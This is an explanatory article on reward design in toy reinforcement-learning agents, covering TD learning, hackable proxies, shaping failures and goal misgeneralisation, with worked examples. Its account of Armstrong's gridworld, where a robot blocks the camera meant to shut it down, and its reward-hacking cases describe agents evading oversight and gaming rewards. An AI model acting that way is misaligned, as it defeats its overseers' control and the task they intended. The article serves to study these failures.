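# Hand-specified success criteria and learned values in toy reinforcement-learning agents

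## What are a success oracle and a learned value structure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. Researchers often study it in toy settings, such as a maze with one exit or a gridworld, where the agent moves between the squares of a small board. These settings are small enough that a person can write down exactly what should happen, then compare what the agent learned with what its designers wanted.

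Any toy reinforcement-learning agent needs labels, which are marks of good or bad, usually numbers, attached to states, actions or outcomes. For example, reaching the exit might earn +1 and stepping into lava −1. A success oracle is a rule, fixed by the designers, that says whether an outcome counts as success. Designers can use it to train the agent, to score the agent afterwards, or both. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, observes that the reward in most reinforcement-learning research comes from this kind of source, a function that a person has explicitly programmed.

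A learned value structure is whatever in the agent ranks outcomes as a result of experience. It may be a table of numbers, a neural network that predicts reward, or a steady preference that shows up in the agent's choices. Neither "success oracle" nor "learned value structure" is a standard term. The literature covers these ideas under reward design, optimal rewards, reward learning and goal misgeneralisation. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in new situations competently pursues a goal that matched the reward only during training.

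### Reward, return and value

Time in these problems runs in steps. At each step the agent is in some state s, which in a gridworld is usually just its square. It takes an action, such as a move north, and the action leads to a new state s′ and a reward r. The state has to hold everything about the past that matters for the future. If a door opens only for an agent that carries a key, the state must record the key as well as the square. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the rule that gives the agent a number at each step of training is the reward function. A success oracle that designers use for training is a reward function or a part of one. (The rest might be a small charge for every step, to discourage dawdling.)

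What the agent tries to maximise is the whole stream of rewards to come, the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it arrives on the next step, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 one step after that. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. For example, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Discounting also favours speed. Without it, a reward of 1 for escaping a maze counts the same after ten thousand steps as after ten.

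The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this as

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s],

where E stands for the average over whatever chance there is in the world and in the policy, and the count of rewards starts at 0 instead of 1. Reward concerns a single step, while value is a forecast over many. A square that pays nothing can have a high value because it lies next to the exit.

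If the only reward is 1 for a success that ends the attempt, and γ = 1, then V(s) is the probability that the agent will succeed from state s. This is the simplest sense in which an agent can have its own notion of how well it is doing. For example, suppose an agent moves left or right at random along a row of five cells and is rewarded only for leaving at the right-hand end. The true values of the cells, from left to right, are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6. If γ is below 1, the value depends on both how likely success is and how soon it will come.

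### Learning values from experience

The agent does not know these values and has to estimate them. One method updates the estimates after an attempt, or episode, ends. It calculates the return that followed each state and moves that state's estimate towards it. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, updates estimates during the episode. Sutton (1988), an early paper on these methods, gives the example of a forecaster who predicts Saturday's weather each day of the week. If the chance of rain goes up between Monday and Tuesday, a TD method immediately raises the forecast for days like Monday. The conventional method changes Monday's forecast only once Saturday comes, raising or lowering it depending on whether it rained.

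The update, which the agent makes after every move from s to s′, is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

V(s) is the old estimate. The quantity r + γV(s′) is a new estimate of the same value, and it is better informed because it includes one step of real experience. The term in brackets is the TD error, the new estimate minus the old one, which is positive when the move turned out better than the agent's table predicted. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far V(s) moves toward the new estimate, so α = 0.5 moves it halfway. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out, the agent can compute this target at every step, whereas the older method needs the entire episode first. The drawback is that the agent updates one estimate using another. Early in training, the neighbouring value V(s′) is itself mostly wrong, so the estimates take a while to settle.

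The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the full procedure. The agent starts with any values, except that a terminal state, where the episode ends, has value 0 because no reward can follow it. At each step, the agent takes the action the policy picks, observes r and s′, updates V(s), and moves on to s′, stopping when the episode ends.

### A corridor of five cells

A corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in cell 0 and always moves right. Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move gives a reward of 0. In this example, γ = 0.9, α = 0.5, and all values start at 0.

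In the first episode, three of the four moves change nothing because each gives a reward of 0 and leads to a cell whose value is 0. The move from cell 3 into cell 4 has a TD error of 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, so V(3) rises to 0.5. In the second episode, the move from cell 2 leads into cell 3, which now has a value of 0.5, so V(2) becomes 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225. V(3) then moves halfway from 0.5 to 1, reaching 0.75.

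| After episode | V(0) | V(1) | V(2) | V(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| Limit | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Value spreads backwards from the reward, one cell per episode. It stops changing when every TD error is zero, which requires V(3) = 1, V(2) = 0.9 × 1, V(1) = 0.9 × 0.9 and V(0) = 0.9 × 0.81. The designers labelled only entry into cell 4, and the agent learned from this that cell 2 is better than cell 1.

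So far the agent has followed a fixed policy and only made forecasts. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that state values alone do not yield a policy, because an agent may know that cell 3 is better than cell 1 without knowing which move leads to cell 3. The common remedy is to learn a value for each pair of state and action, usually written Q(s, a), and take the action with the highest value. In a corridor, the agent can simply know where left and right lead. It now chooses its own moves. For each move, it adds the reward it last received for that move (0 if it has never made it) to the discounted value of the cell the move leads to, and it takes the move with the higher total.

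Now suppose the reward moves to the other end. Reaching cell 0 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while reaching cell 4 still ends the episode but gives no reward. This changes the oracle but not the table, so the agent starts in cell 2 with the limiting values it had already learned. The cell on its left has a value of 0.81 and the cell on its right has a value of 1, so it moves right, then right again into cell 4, and receives no reward. The last move has a TD error of 0 − 1 = −1, which lowers V(3) from 1 to 0.5.

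On its next attempt the agent turns left, although it has no information about the new reward. It does so because 0.81 is more than 0.5, and the 0.81 is left over from when cell 1 was three moves from the old reward. The agent then moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2, and each move lowers the value of the cell it leaves. It enters cell 0 only on the sixth move, once V(2) has fallen to about 0.70, below the outdated 0.729 that the table still holds for cell 0. After that, the values come to favor moving left, with V(1) approaching 1 and V(2) approaching 0.9. V(3) stays at 0.5 as long as the agent has no reason to go back there, although an agent moving left from that cell could expect 0.81.

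If the agent had kept its original rule of always moving right, it would never have found the new reward. It would have visited only cells 2 and 3, so V(0) and V(1) would have kept their old values while V(2) and V(3) decayed towards zero. Zero would have been correct for those two cells, because a value function describes the reward that a particular policy will collect. A value of zero for cell 2 would therefore reflect the agent's policy as well as the corridor.

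### Three things that "success" can mean

Suppose the corridor contains a robot and its charger is in cell 4. The task criterion is what the designers want, which is for the robot to reach its charger. The label comes from the code that gives a reward of 1 for entering cell 4. The learned ranking is the agent's set of values, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. As long as the charger stays in cell 4, all three agree, and the robot succeeds by each of them.

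The task criterion, the label and the learned ranking can disagree in two ways. If somebody moves the charger to cell 0 but forgets to change the code, the label no longer matches the criterion, and the robot keeps earning full reward at a cell with no charger. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well on the reward it is given but badly on the task criterion. If somebody moves the charger and changes the code, the label and criterion agree, but the learned ranking lags behind both until the agent has new experience. The two faults look the same to someone watching the robot walk to the wrong end, but the first needs a better rule and the second needs more training.

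The criterion and the label are separate even when success seems clearly defined. Mathewson's example is the board game Go. The program that mastered it received a reward of zero on every move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. But Go's rule sets do not always agree about who has won, so the designers had to adopt one computable scoring rule, which matches the others except in rare edge cases. Their choice determined where the small gap between the criterion and the label falls.

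The critic is the part of an agent that computes its value function. Singh, Lewis and colleagues warn in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the word has two uses. In the standard diagram of reinforcement learning, the "critic" is in the environment and issues the reward, while the "adaptive critic" is inside the agent and estimates values. The adaptive critic is the one that learns, and it is usually what people have in mind when they ask what an agent values.

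An essay on AI alignment, *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*, uses the critic in this sense to show how the three meanings differ. It imagines a chatbot whose critic learns from human ratings. The designers want honest answers (the criterion), the raters reward answers that look honest to them (the label), and the critic learns to predict the ratings (the ranking). The critic could learn to prefer text that matches what is true or text that matches what the user believes. These rules look about equally complex, but the second predicts the ratings better because it also predicts them correctly when the rater is mistaken, so the author expects the critic to learn that one. This is a thought experiment about a deliberately simplified design, with no trained system behind it, and the author advises taking the analysis with a grain of salt. In this example, a critic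 that predicted the ratings more accurately would not solve the problem, because the ratings reflect the raters' opinions, including their mistakes.

### Other things that papers call an oracle

The word "oracle" refers to at least two other things in this literature, and one paper contains both. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) studied whether an agent could learn a reward function from preferences, meaning someone's judgements about which of two attempts was better. In their simulated flight tasks, one jet had to follow another, chase it, or use it as a reference while landing. For each task, they wrote a reward function and treated it as the truth.

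Bewley and colleagues used a program to answer the preference questions because people are slow and expensive to ask. The program is an oracle in the sense of a simulated teacher: it compared two flights and favoured the one with the higher total under the true reward. It gave up to 1,000 answers per run, and the learning agent had to reconstruct a reward function from them. Bewley and colleagues concede that a perfectly rational teacher is unrealistic, so they also had it make mistakes. Performance held up until the teacher was wrong about a fifth of the time.

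For comparison, Bewley and colleagues also ran agents with direct access to the true reward. Papers often call this kind of baseline an oracle too. They measured how far an agent with a learned reward fell short of the baseline, as a fraction of how far a randomly acting agent fell short. A score of 0 means the agent did as well as the baseline, and a score of 1 means it did no better than chance. In the chase task, agents whose reward came from a neural network had a median score of −0.030, slightly better than the baseline, so an oracle in this second sense is not necessarily the best possible agent. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may have given more helpful guidance along the way.

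A success oracle is a rule that labels outcomes directly, which distinguishes it from both a baseline agent and a simulated teacher. The teacher only answers questions, and the agent has to infer the labels from the answers. The three are easy to confuse because they can all use the same code. In the flight experiments, the true reward function determined the teacher's preferences, guided the baseline agents, and scored all the agents at the end. For the agents that learned from preferences, which never saw the function, it was a success oracle only when used for scoring.

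### What the agent learns and what stays fixed

"The agent learned what is good" can mean that it learned which states lead to success or that it learned what counts as success. In the corridor, the agent learned from experience that cell 2 is better than cell 1. The label that made entering cell 4 worth 1 was an input, and no experience in the corridor could have altered it.

Singh and colleagues explain the difference by comparison with animals. Primary rewards, such as food, work through machinery that evolution has hard-wired. Secondary rewards are things an animal has learned to associate with primary ones, so that the prediction of reward comes to act as a reward itself. An agent's reward function corresponds to the primary kind and its value function to the secondary. Unlike a primary reward, a secondary reward loses its power unless the primary reward keeps following it. Similarly,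 the corridor agent's V(3) halved the first time cell 4 gave no reward.

In other designs, the labels are learned. A search procedure can try many reward functions and keep those whose agents do best on an outer measure, called the fitness function. An agent can train an internal reward model to predict outside feedback, then use the model's output as reward when that feedback is absent. An agent's labels can also change with its history according to some rule. In each case, the designers don't write the labels, but the labels still depend on something the designers fixed in advance.

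| Design | What stays fixed | What experience or search supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written labels | The reward function | Values of states and actions |
| Labels from a teacher | The teacher's way of judging, and the method that turns judgements into reward | A reward model, then values |
| Labels from evolution or search | The fitness function and the range of candidate reward functions | A reward function across generations, then values within one lifetime |
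| Labels from the agent's own history | The learning rule that forms and revises labels | The labels, and values along with them |

These are differences of degree, and one agent can mix them. For example, it might have a hand-written penalty for collisions and learned labels for everything else. Every row has values in its right-hand column, so evidence that an agent has learned values doesn't by itself show which row it belongs in. An experimenter has to determine what would change the labels. Changing the corridor agent's labels requires editing its code, but if an agent has a teacher, its labels may change when the teacher changes her mind.

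Whether the reward comes from inside or outside the agent is a poor guide for sorting the designs. Singh and colleagues point out that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, including those that depend on food outside it. These signals still count as part of the learner's environment, because in their scheme the learner is only the part that makes decisions. A robot can carry a hunger signal in its own circuits, but if an engineer wrote the formula for that signal, its labels are as hand-written as those of the corridor.

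Whether anything in the middle column can be free of human choice is a matter of opinion. Mathewson thinks rewards will continue to come from people. He grants that an evolutionary search might find reward functions without much direct help, though it could take a long time, but he thinks somebody would still have to judge whether the resulting behaviour was intelligent or interesting. That argument shows that people will continue to assess agents, but not quite that they must supply the labels agents learn from, since someone could judge the final behaviour without having helped set the reward.

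Mathewson also raises a practical point about studying the lower rows of the table. When the reward is part of the environment, every agent faces the same one, so researchers can compare agents fairly against a single definition of success. They lose that common measure when each agent carries its own reward, because two agents that both report high reward may have done entirely different things. Experimenters who let agents acquire their own labels therefore need an outside success oracle for scoring, even if no agent trains on it.

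## What goes wrong when designers write the labels by hand?

When designers use a success oracle as a training signal, the agent changes its behaviour to get whatever the rule rewards. A small gap between the rule and the task criterion can then grow during training, because the agent keeps trying new behaviour and repeats what gets more reward.

### A robot, six blocks and a camera

Stuart Armstrong's *A toy model of the control problem* (2015) describes a gridworld meant to show this. A robot can push six blocks around a small board with a hole in the bottom right-hand corner. Its designers want it to push one block into the hole and stop, so they give it a reward of 1 if a block is in the hole at the end, minus a tiny penalty for each step. But the reward signal is noisy, and one block in the hole produces the reward with a probability of only 0.99. Two blocks raise the probability to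 0.9999 and six raise it to 0.999999999999, so the robot has a slight incentive to push in all six.

As a safeguard, the designers also place a camera in the bottom left-hand corner, pointing along the bottom row towards the hole. A simple program switches the robot off as soon as the camera shows a block in the hole. But if the robot first leaves a block in the bottom row, that block hides the hole from the camera, and the robot can push in the other blocks before the program reacts.

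*DQN agent in toy control problem* describes a version that two readers of the post built to run in a web browser. Each of the board's 35 squares can be empty, hold a block or hold the robot, so a table of values would need up to 3³⁵ entries, or about 5 × 10¹⁶. The builders instead used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action in a given state. When a block reaches the hole, it disappears and gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.8. (The builders found that Armstrong's 0.99 greatly slowed learning.) The program then checks the bottom row. If the row has no block, the camera has a clear view and the attempt ends. Otherwise the attempt continues, for up to 1,000 steps.

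The browser version's rules give the robot a much stronger incentive to misbehave than Armstrong's did. In his version, the five extra blocks are worth less than 0.01 in total. In the browser version, each block earns a separate reward, so one block is worth 0.8 on average and six are worth up to 4.8.

The agent seemed to learn to push a block into the hole within 3,000 actions. By 30,000 actions it seemed to be pushing a block into the bottom row first, although according to the page it is hard to tell what the network had learned. In a later account on the same website, *AI Risk Demos*, the agent learns to block the camera after perhaps 100,000 trials. Neither page states how many agents were trained or how often the strategy appeared, so the demo is more an illustration than an experiment.

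A DQN has no model of the camera, so, as *AI Risk Demos* explains, it has to block the view and then push in several blocks by accident before it can start to favour that sequence. An agent that plans ahead can find the strategy without having tried it. Armstrong later programmed a simplified version, *Toy model of the AI control problem animated version*, in which he could calculate the value of every action exactly and vary how far ahead the robot planned. At a planning depth of 6, the robot pushes one box into the hole and the camera turns it off, as intended. At a depth of 17, it blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes, and at 20 it pushes in all of them. The labels are the same at every depth, so a designer who tested only shallow planners would have seen nothing wrong.

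The result also depends on the exact numbers. In Armstrong's original rules, a twenty-step detour to block the camera would be worthwhile only if the penalty per step were less than 0.0005. That may be why a reader who experimented with a demo found that the intended behaviour was optimal under the rules as written. The reader reported this in a comment on a crosspost of the animated version.

### When can a proxy be hacked?

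Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they called the first formal definition of this kind of failure. It compares a true reward function, R₁, which captures the task criterion, with a proxy, R₂, which the agent is trained on. For any policy π, let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the returns it can expect under each. The pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

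J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

An agent could then switch from π′ to π and raise its proxy score while doing worse at the real task. If no two policies fit this description, the pair of reward functions is unhackable. The definition allows ties, so an unhackable proxy can give equal scores to some policies that differ under the true reward, as long as it never ranks two policies in the opposite order.

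Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two has twice the true reward. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, because any list with a higher proxy score includes at least as many rooms.

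This guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, on a random half of days, and earns an average of 0.5 under both reward functions. Another cleans only the kitchen, every day, and earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, although it does half as much cleaning.

The paper's main theorem generalises this. If the agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same score. The reason is that an agent can blend behaviours in any proportion. Suppose the two reward functions agree on the best policy and the worst. An agent could toss a weighted coin at the start, following the best policy with probability λ and the worst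 one otherwise. Now take any third policy. Some value of λ makes the blend exactly as good as this policy under the true reward, and some value makes it exactly as good under the proxy. If those values are 0.5 and 0.7, then a blend with λ = 0.6 beats the third policy under the true reward and loses to it under the proxy, which makes the pair hackable. To avoid this, the two values of λ have to match for every policy, in which case the reward functions rank everything identically. (This argument assumes that the agent can remember its coin toss. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for agents without memory by a longer route.)

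Non-trivial unhackable proxies are rare because a useful proxy usually leaves something out, and for some random mixture of behaviours that omission produces a wrong trade-off. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, since those sets still allow mixing. If the agent has only a finite list of policies, some unhackable proxy always exists. But Skalse's later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, downplays this result because such a proxy can be little more than a slightly altered copy of the true reward.

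An agent may never come across the policies that exploit a hackable proxy, which makes the theorem less alarming. The definition of "hackable" also includes harmless cases. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable if the robot could in principle solve climate change while earning a low proxy reward. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who wrote proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

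*Correlated Proxies* (2024) suggested a less strict approach, which requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that a base policy encounters. An agent optimised for the proxy is hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy did, so small reversals in the ranking don't count as hacking on their own.

### Experts write rewards for a hungry agent

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how often competent people write bad proxies when the criterion is simple and they know what it is. They used a gridworld called Hungry-Thirsty, which has food in one corner, water in another, and walls blocking some of the moves between squares. At each step the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. It becomes thirsty with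 a probability of 0.1 on every step and stays thirsty until it drinks. The task criterion is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry, so water matters only because the agent needs it to eat.

A reward function in this study is a list of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Written as a reward, the criterion pays 1 whenever the agent is fed and 0 otherwise. Designers are often tempted to write something else, because an agent may take a long time to stumble on food when it isn't thirsty. (Singh and colleagues had already searched this world for rewards that work better than the criterion itself.)

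Booth and colleagues first tested whether a reward function that works well for one learner also works well for another. They used 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of Q(s, a) values, and trained ten agents on each function in each setting. They ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed, then used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings under different discount factors γ and step sizes α. Tau is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.07 between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 and 0.11 between α = 0.25 and α = 0.05, and the highest value in these comparisons was 0.12.

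One reward function gave the agent −1 in every situation except being neither hungry nor thirsty, for which it gave 0.1. With γ = 0.8, agents trained on it were fed for an average of about 87,000 to 102,000 of the 400,000 training steps. With γ = 0.99, the average fell to about 5,000 to 20,000. Some of the disorder in the rankings could be noise, since each position was based on only ten agents, but this reversal held up over 1,000 further trials.

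Reward functions that ranked high with one learning algorithm did not reliably rank high with another. Booth and colleagues tested 107 hand-written reward functions with Q-learning and three neural-network methods, DDQN, PPO and A2C. The correlations between the algorithms' rankings ran from −0.08 to 0.25. In five of the six pairings, the two algorithms had different best reward functions. The exception was PPO and A2C, which both did best with the task criterion itself as the reward.

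Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that the designer has tuned the reward to one learner. It can also distort research. If someone tunes a reward to an algorithm and performance drops when they remove a component, the component may have been useful, or the reward may have suited only the original version.

The 107 reward functions came from a study of 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. For all 12 placements of food and water, the researchers compared the best policy under each submitted reward with the best policy under the criterion. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. More than half of the participants had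 specified the wrong task, even though they had only four labels to fill in.

| Reward function | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Fed but thirsty | Fed, not thirsty | Best policy under this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task criterion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Drink when thirsty, otherwise go and eat |
| Participant 25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 | Stay at the water and keep drinking |
| Participant 23 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Correct if food is near; stay hungry but not thirsty if it is far |

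Participant 25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being only hungry was better than being only thirsty. 83% of participants reasoned similarly. This ranking is sensible for grading situations one at a time, but an agent adds up its rewards, so it can collect a reward of 0.3 on most steps by standing at the water, without risking the walk to the food.

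Participant 23's reward shows why the layout matters. On the smaller board this participant used, the food is three steps from the water in the easiest layout and nine in the hardest. The agent has a 0.9³, or 73%, chance of walking three steps without becoming thirsty, but only a 39% chance of walking nine. With the food that far away, the agent does better to stay near the water and collect 0.5 on most steps. The participant had remarked during the session that a positive reward for quenched thirst might keep the agent at the water, but still used one. Only 30% of participants mentioned rewards accumulating.

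Participants also overfitted. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them discarded a reward that kept DDQN agents fed for 138,092 steps and submitted one that kept them fed for only 1,031. This measure seems a little harsh, because participants were told to get the best result with an algorithm they chose themselves, and the test replaced that algorithm. The finding about invalid rewards doesn't have this problem, but it comes from a single gridworld and a one-hour session, and designers with more time might have caught some of their mistakes.

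### Paying for progress

Almost all the participants (97%) rewarded the agent for progress toward success, even though every available algorithm could learn from the success criterion alone. This practice, called reward shaping, helps when success is rare because the agent gets useful feedback before it first succeeds, but it can also change which policy is best.

In the five-cell corridor, entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ = 0.9. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 0.25 for each entry into cell 3, to encourage the agent to keep going right. From cell 3, entering cell 4 gives a return of 1, but pacing between cells 3 and 2 gives 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.9³ × 0.25 + …, or about 1.18. The best policy is now to pace forever and never finish the episode.

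Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) published a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′. If Φ is 0.25 for cell 3 and 0 elsewhere, the agent gains 0.225 for entering cell 3 and loses 0.25 for leaving it. From cell 3, finishing is now worth 0.75 and pacing forever is worth −0.25. The difference is 1, the same as with no bonus.

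Designers have often shaped rewards less carefully. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal without reaching it. In a boat-racing game that Amodei and Clark described in 2016, the agent received points for hitting targets along the course. It drove in circles, hitting the same targets instead of finishing the lap.

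One might hope that a small amount of this would do only a small amount of harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that it can be disastrous. They ask what happens when a reward function mixes the true reward of a state with its value, so that the agent earns something for reaching a state that is merely useful. If r is the true reward, V the value function under the best policy and r̂ the reward used in training, the mixture is

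r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV,

where β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of mixing. (Multiplying r̂ by a positive number or adding a constant to it makes no difference.)

The example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental state gives −1 and the terminal state gives a large reward, M. "Terminal" here means that the state is wanted for its own sake, and the episode continues after it. The agent can choose to move or stay. In the common state, an attempt to move takes the agent to the instrumental state with a small probability, ε, and otherwise fails. From the instrumental state it can move straight to the terminal state, which always sends it back to the common state. The objective is the long-run average reward per step.

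Suppose M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step in each of the others. It earns 99 over 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible. The instrumental state has a negative reward but a very high value, because an agent there has finished the long wait and is one move from a reward of 100. The formulas in the appendix to the extended version by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the values below, with the common state's value set to 0.

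| State | True reward r | Value V | Training reward with β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 97.1 | 1.94 |
| Terminal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.97 |

With 3% mixing, the reward for the terminal state has hardly changed. But an agent can now earn 1.94 per step by staying in the instrumental state, compared with about 1.00 for going round the cycle. So it stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average possible in this world. For these values of M and ε, any β above about 0.02 is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the degree of mixing, the same thing happens if M is large enough and ε small enough.

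For this to happen, the agent must be unable to visit the high-reward states often, but able to often visit a state that has high value and a true reward well below average. Hungry-Thirsty with distant food looks much like this. Quenched thirst has high value and is easy to maintain but earns no true reward in itself, and the agent can't reach the food reliably. This would explain why Participant 23's reward failed only when the food was far away.

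The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that real reward functions will fit their exact definition of mixing. They focus on rewards learned from people's choices, where the problem arises because people tend to choose things that will benefit them later. But they note that hand-written shaping often has the same effect.

### Can designers read, test and repair the rule?

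Designers can at least read, test and fix a hand-written rule, which is much harder to do with labels stored in a neural network's weights. How much this helps depends on the failure.

Reading the reward rule would have caught the worst flaw in the block-pushing example. Commenters on Armstrong's post asked why anyone would reward every block instead of rewarding the first and penalising the rest. One suggested ending the run whenever something obstructs the camera, which is also a simple fix. Another conceded that the example makes the problem easy to see but just as easy to dismiss. The flaw in the noisy version is harder to catch, because a rule that gives a reward of 1 for a block in the hole looks correct. A reader would also have to know about the noise and work out how it affects the robot's incentives.

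Most participants in the Hungry-Thirsty study didn't catch their mistakes by reading over their rewards, even though they had only four numbers to check. Booth and colleagues found the invalid rewards by calculating the best policy in every layout, and designers would have caught them before training if they had run the same check. It would also reveal the error in the three-state example, where a reader could easily miss a 1.94 beside a 99.97 in the list of rewards. In larger worlds, designers usually can't calculate the best policy, so they have to train an agent and watch it, which reveals only the failures that this agent has found so far.

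Designers can't detect overfitting just by reading a reward rule, because it depends on the learner as well as the rule. They can look for it by training other algorithms on the same reward. Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help a particular algorithm learn, so that experimenters can still score every agent against the first version. Designers could still overfit the second version, but these scores would show if agents did worse at the task as a result.

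More recent papers have tried to give designers better tools. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a measure of how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between samples of behaviour. In a test with 11 practitioners in Hungry-Thirsty, access to this measure raised by 41% the rate at which they picked reward functions that trained good agents. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), had people write rewards for Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game. The measure helped there too, but participants still went through about 40 iterations of their designs. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) addresses the problem of means and ends more directly, by building the reward from outcomes that people say they care about and leaving out intermediate behaviour.

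Designers can also start with a flawed rule and repair it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy and proves that, under its assumptions, the corrected proxy is not hackable in the less strict sense, which counts hacking only when the agent ends up worse than a reference policy. This target is easier to achieve than the one Skalse and colleagues set, but it depends on having a good reference policy.

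Language models now write some reward code, and it fails in familiar ways. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined reward functions from two such systems, Eureka and URDP, on 20 tasks in which a robot hand manipulates objects. Agents gamed 10.4% of Eureka's reward functions and 4.7% of URDP's, earning high rewards while failing the task. Another 21.2% of Eureka's and 12.6% of URDP's gave the agent no useful signal to learn from. The paper promotes a rival method, so its test may not be the most favourable to the older systems.

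*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) treats such code like any other software, with a cycle of writing, testing and debugging. Its diagnostics check for signs that training has gone wrong, but they gave false alarms on walking and running tasks, which had no yes-or-no criterion for the success-based rules to use.

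## What does an agent come to value when its labels are fixed?

An agent can learn to pursue the wrong thing even when every label is correct. In the five-cell corridor, the only reward came from entering cell 4. An agent that heads for cell 4 and an agent that always moves right earn the same reward, so nothing in training favours the first over the second. They would behave differently only in a longer corridor, if they started to the right of cell 4, where reaching it means moving left.

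### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this happening in neural-network agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

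This is goal misgeneralisation. It differs from reward hacking because the rule was correct and the agents scored badly on it. It also differs from plain incompetence, such as falling into a pit. Langosco and colleagues make that distinction precise by comparing how probable it is that an agent's path came from pursuing some reward function with how probable it is that the path came from a fixed set of responses with no goal. In goal misgeneralisation, pursuing a reward function is the more probable explanation, but the agent earns little of the intended reward. In a small gridworld, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path from an agent that had memorised one route and then got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger worlds.

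Coin counts alone can hide the problem, because an agent running to the end will often touch a coin on its way. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Varied training helped less in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Agents trained with the cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was, and agents trained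 with the cheese at different spots in a small region near the corner still relied on location.

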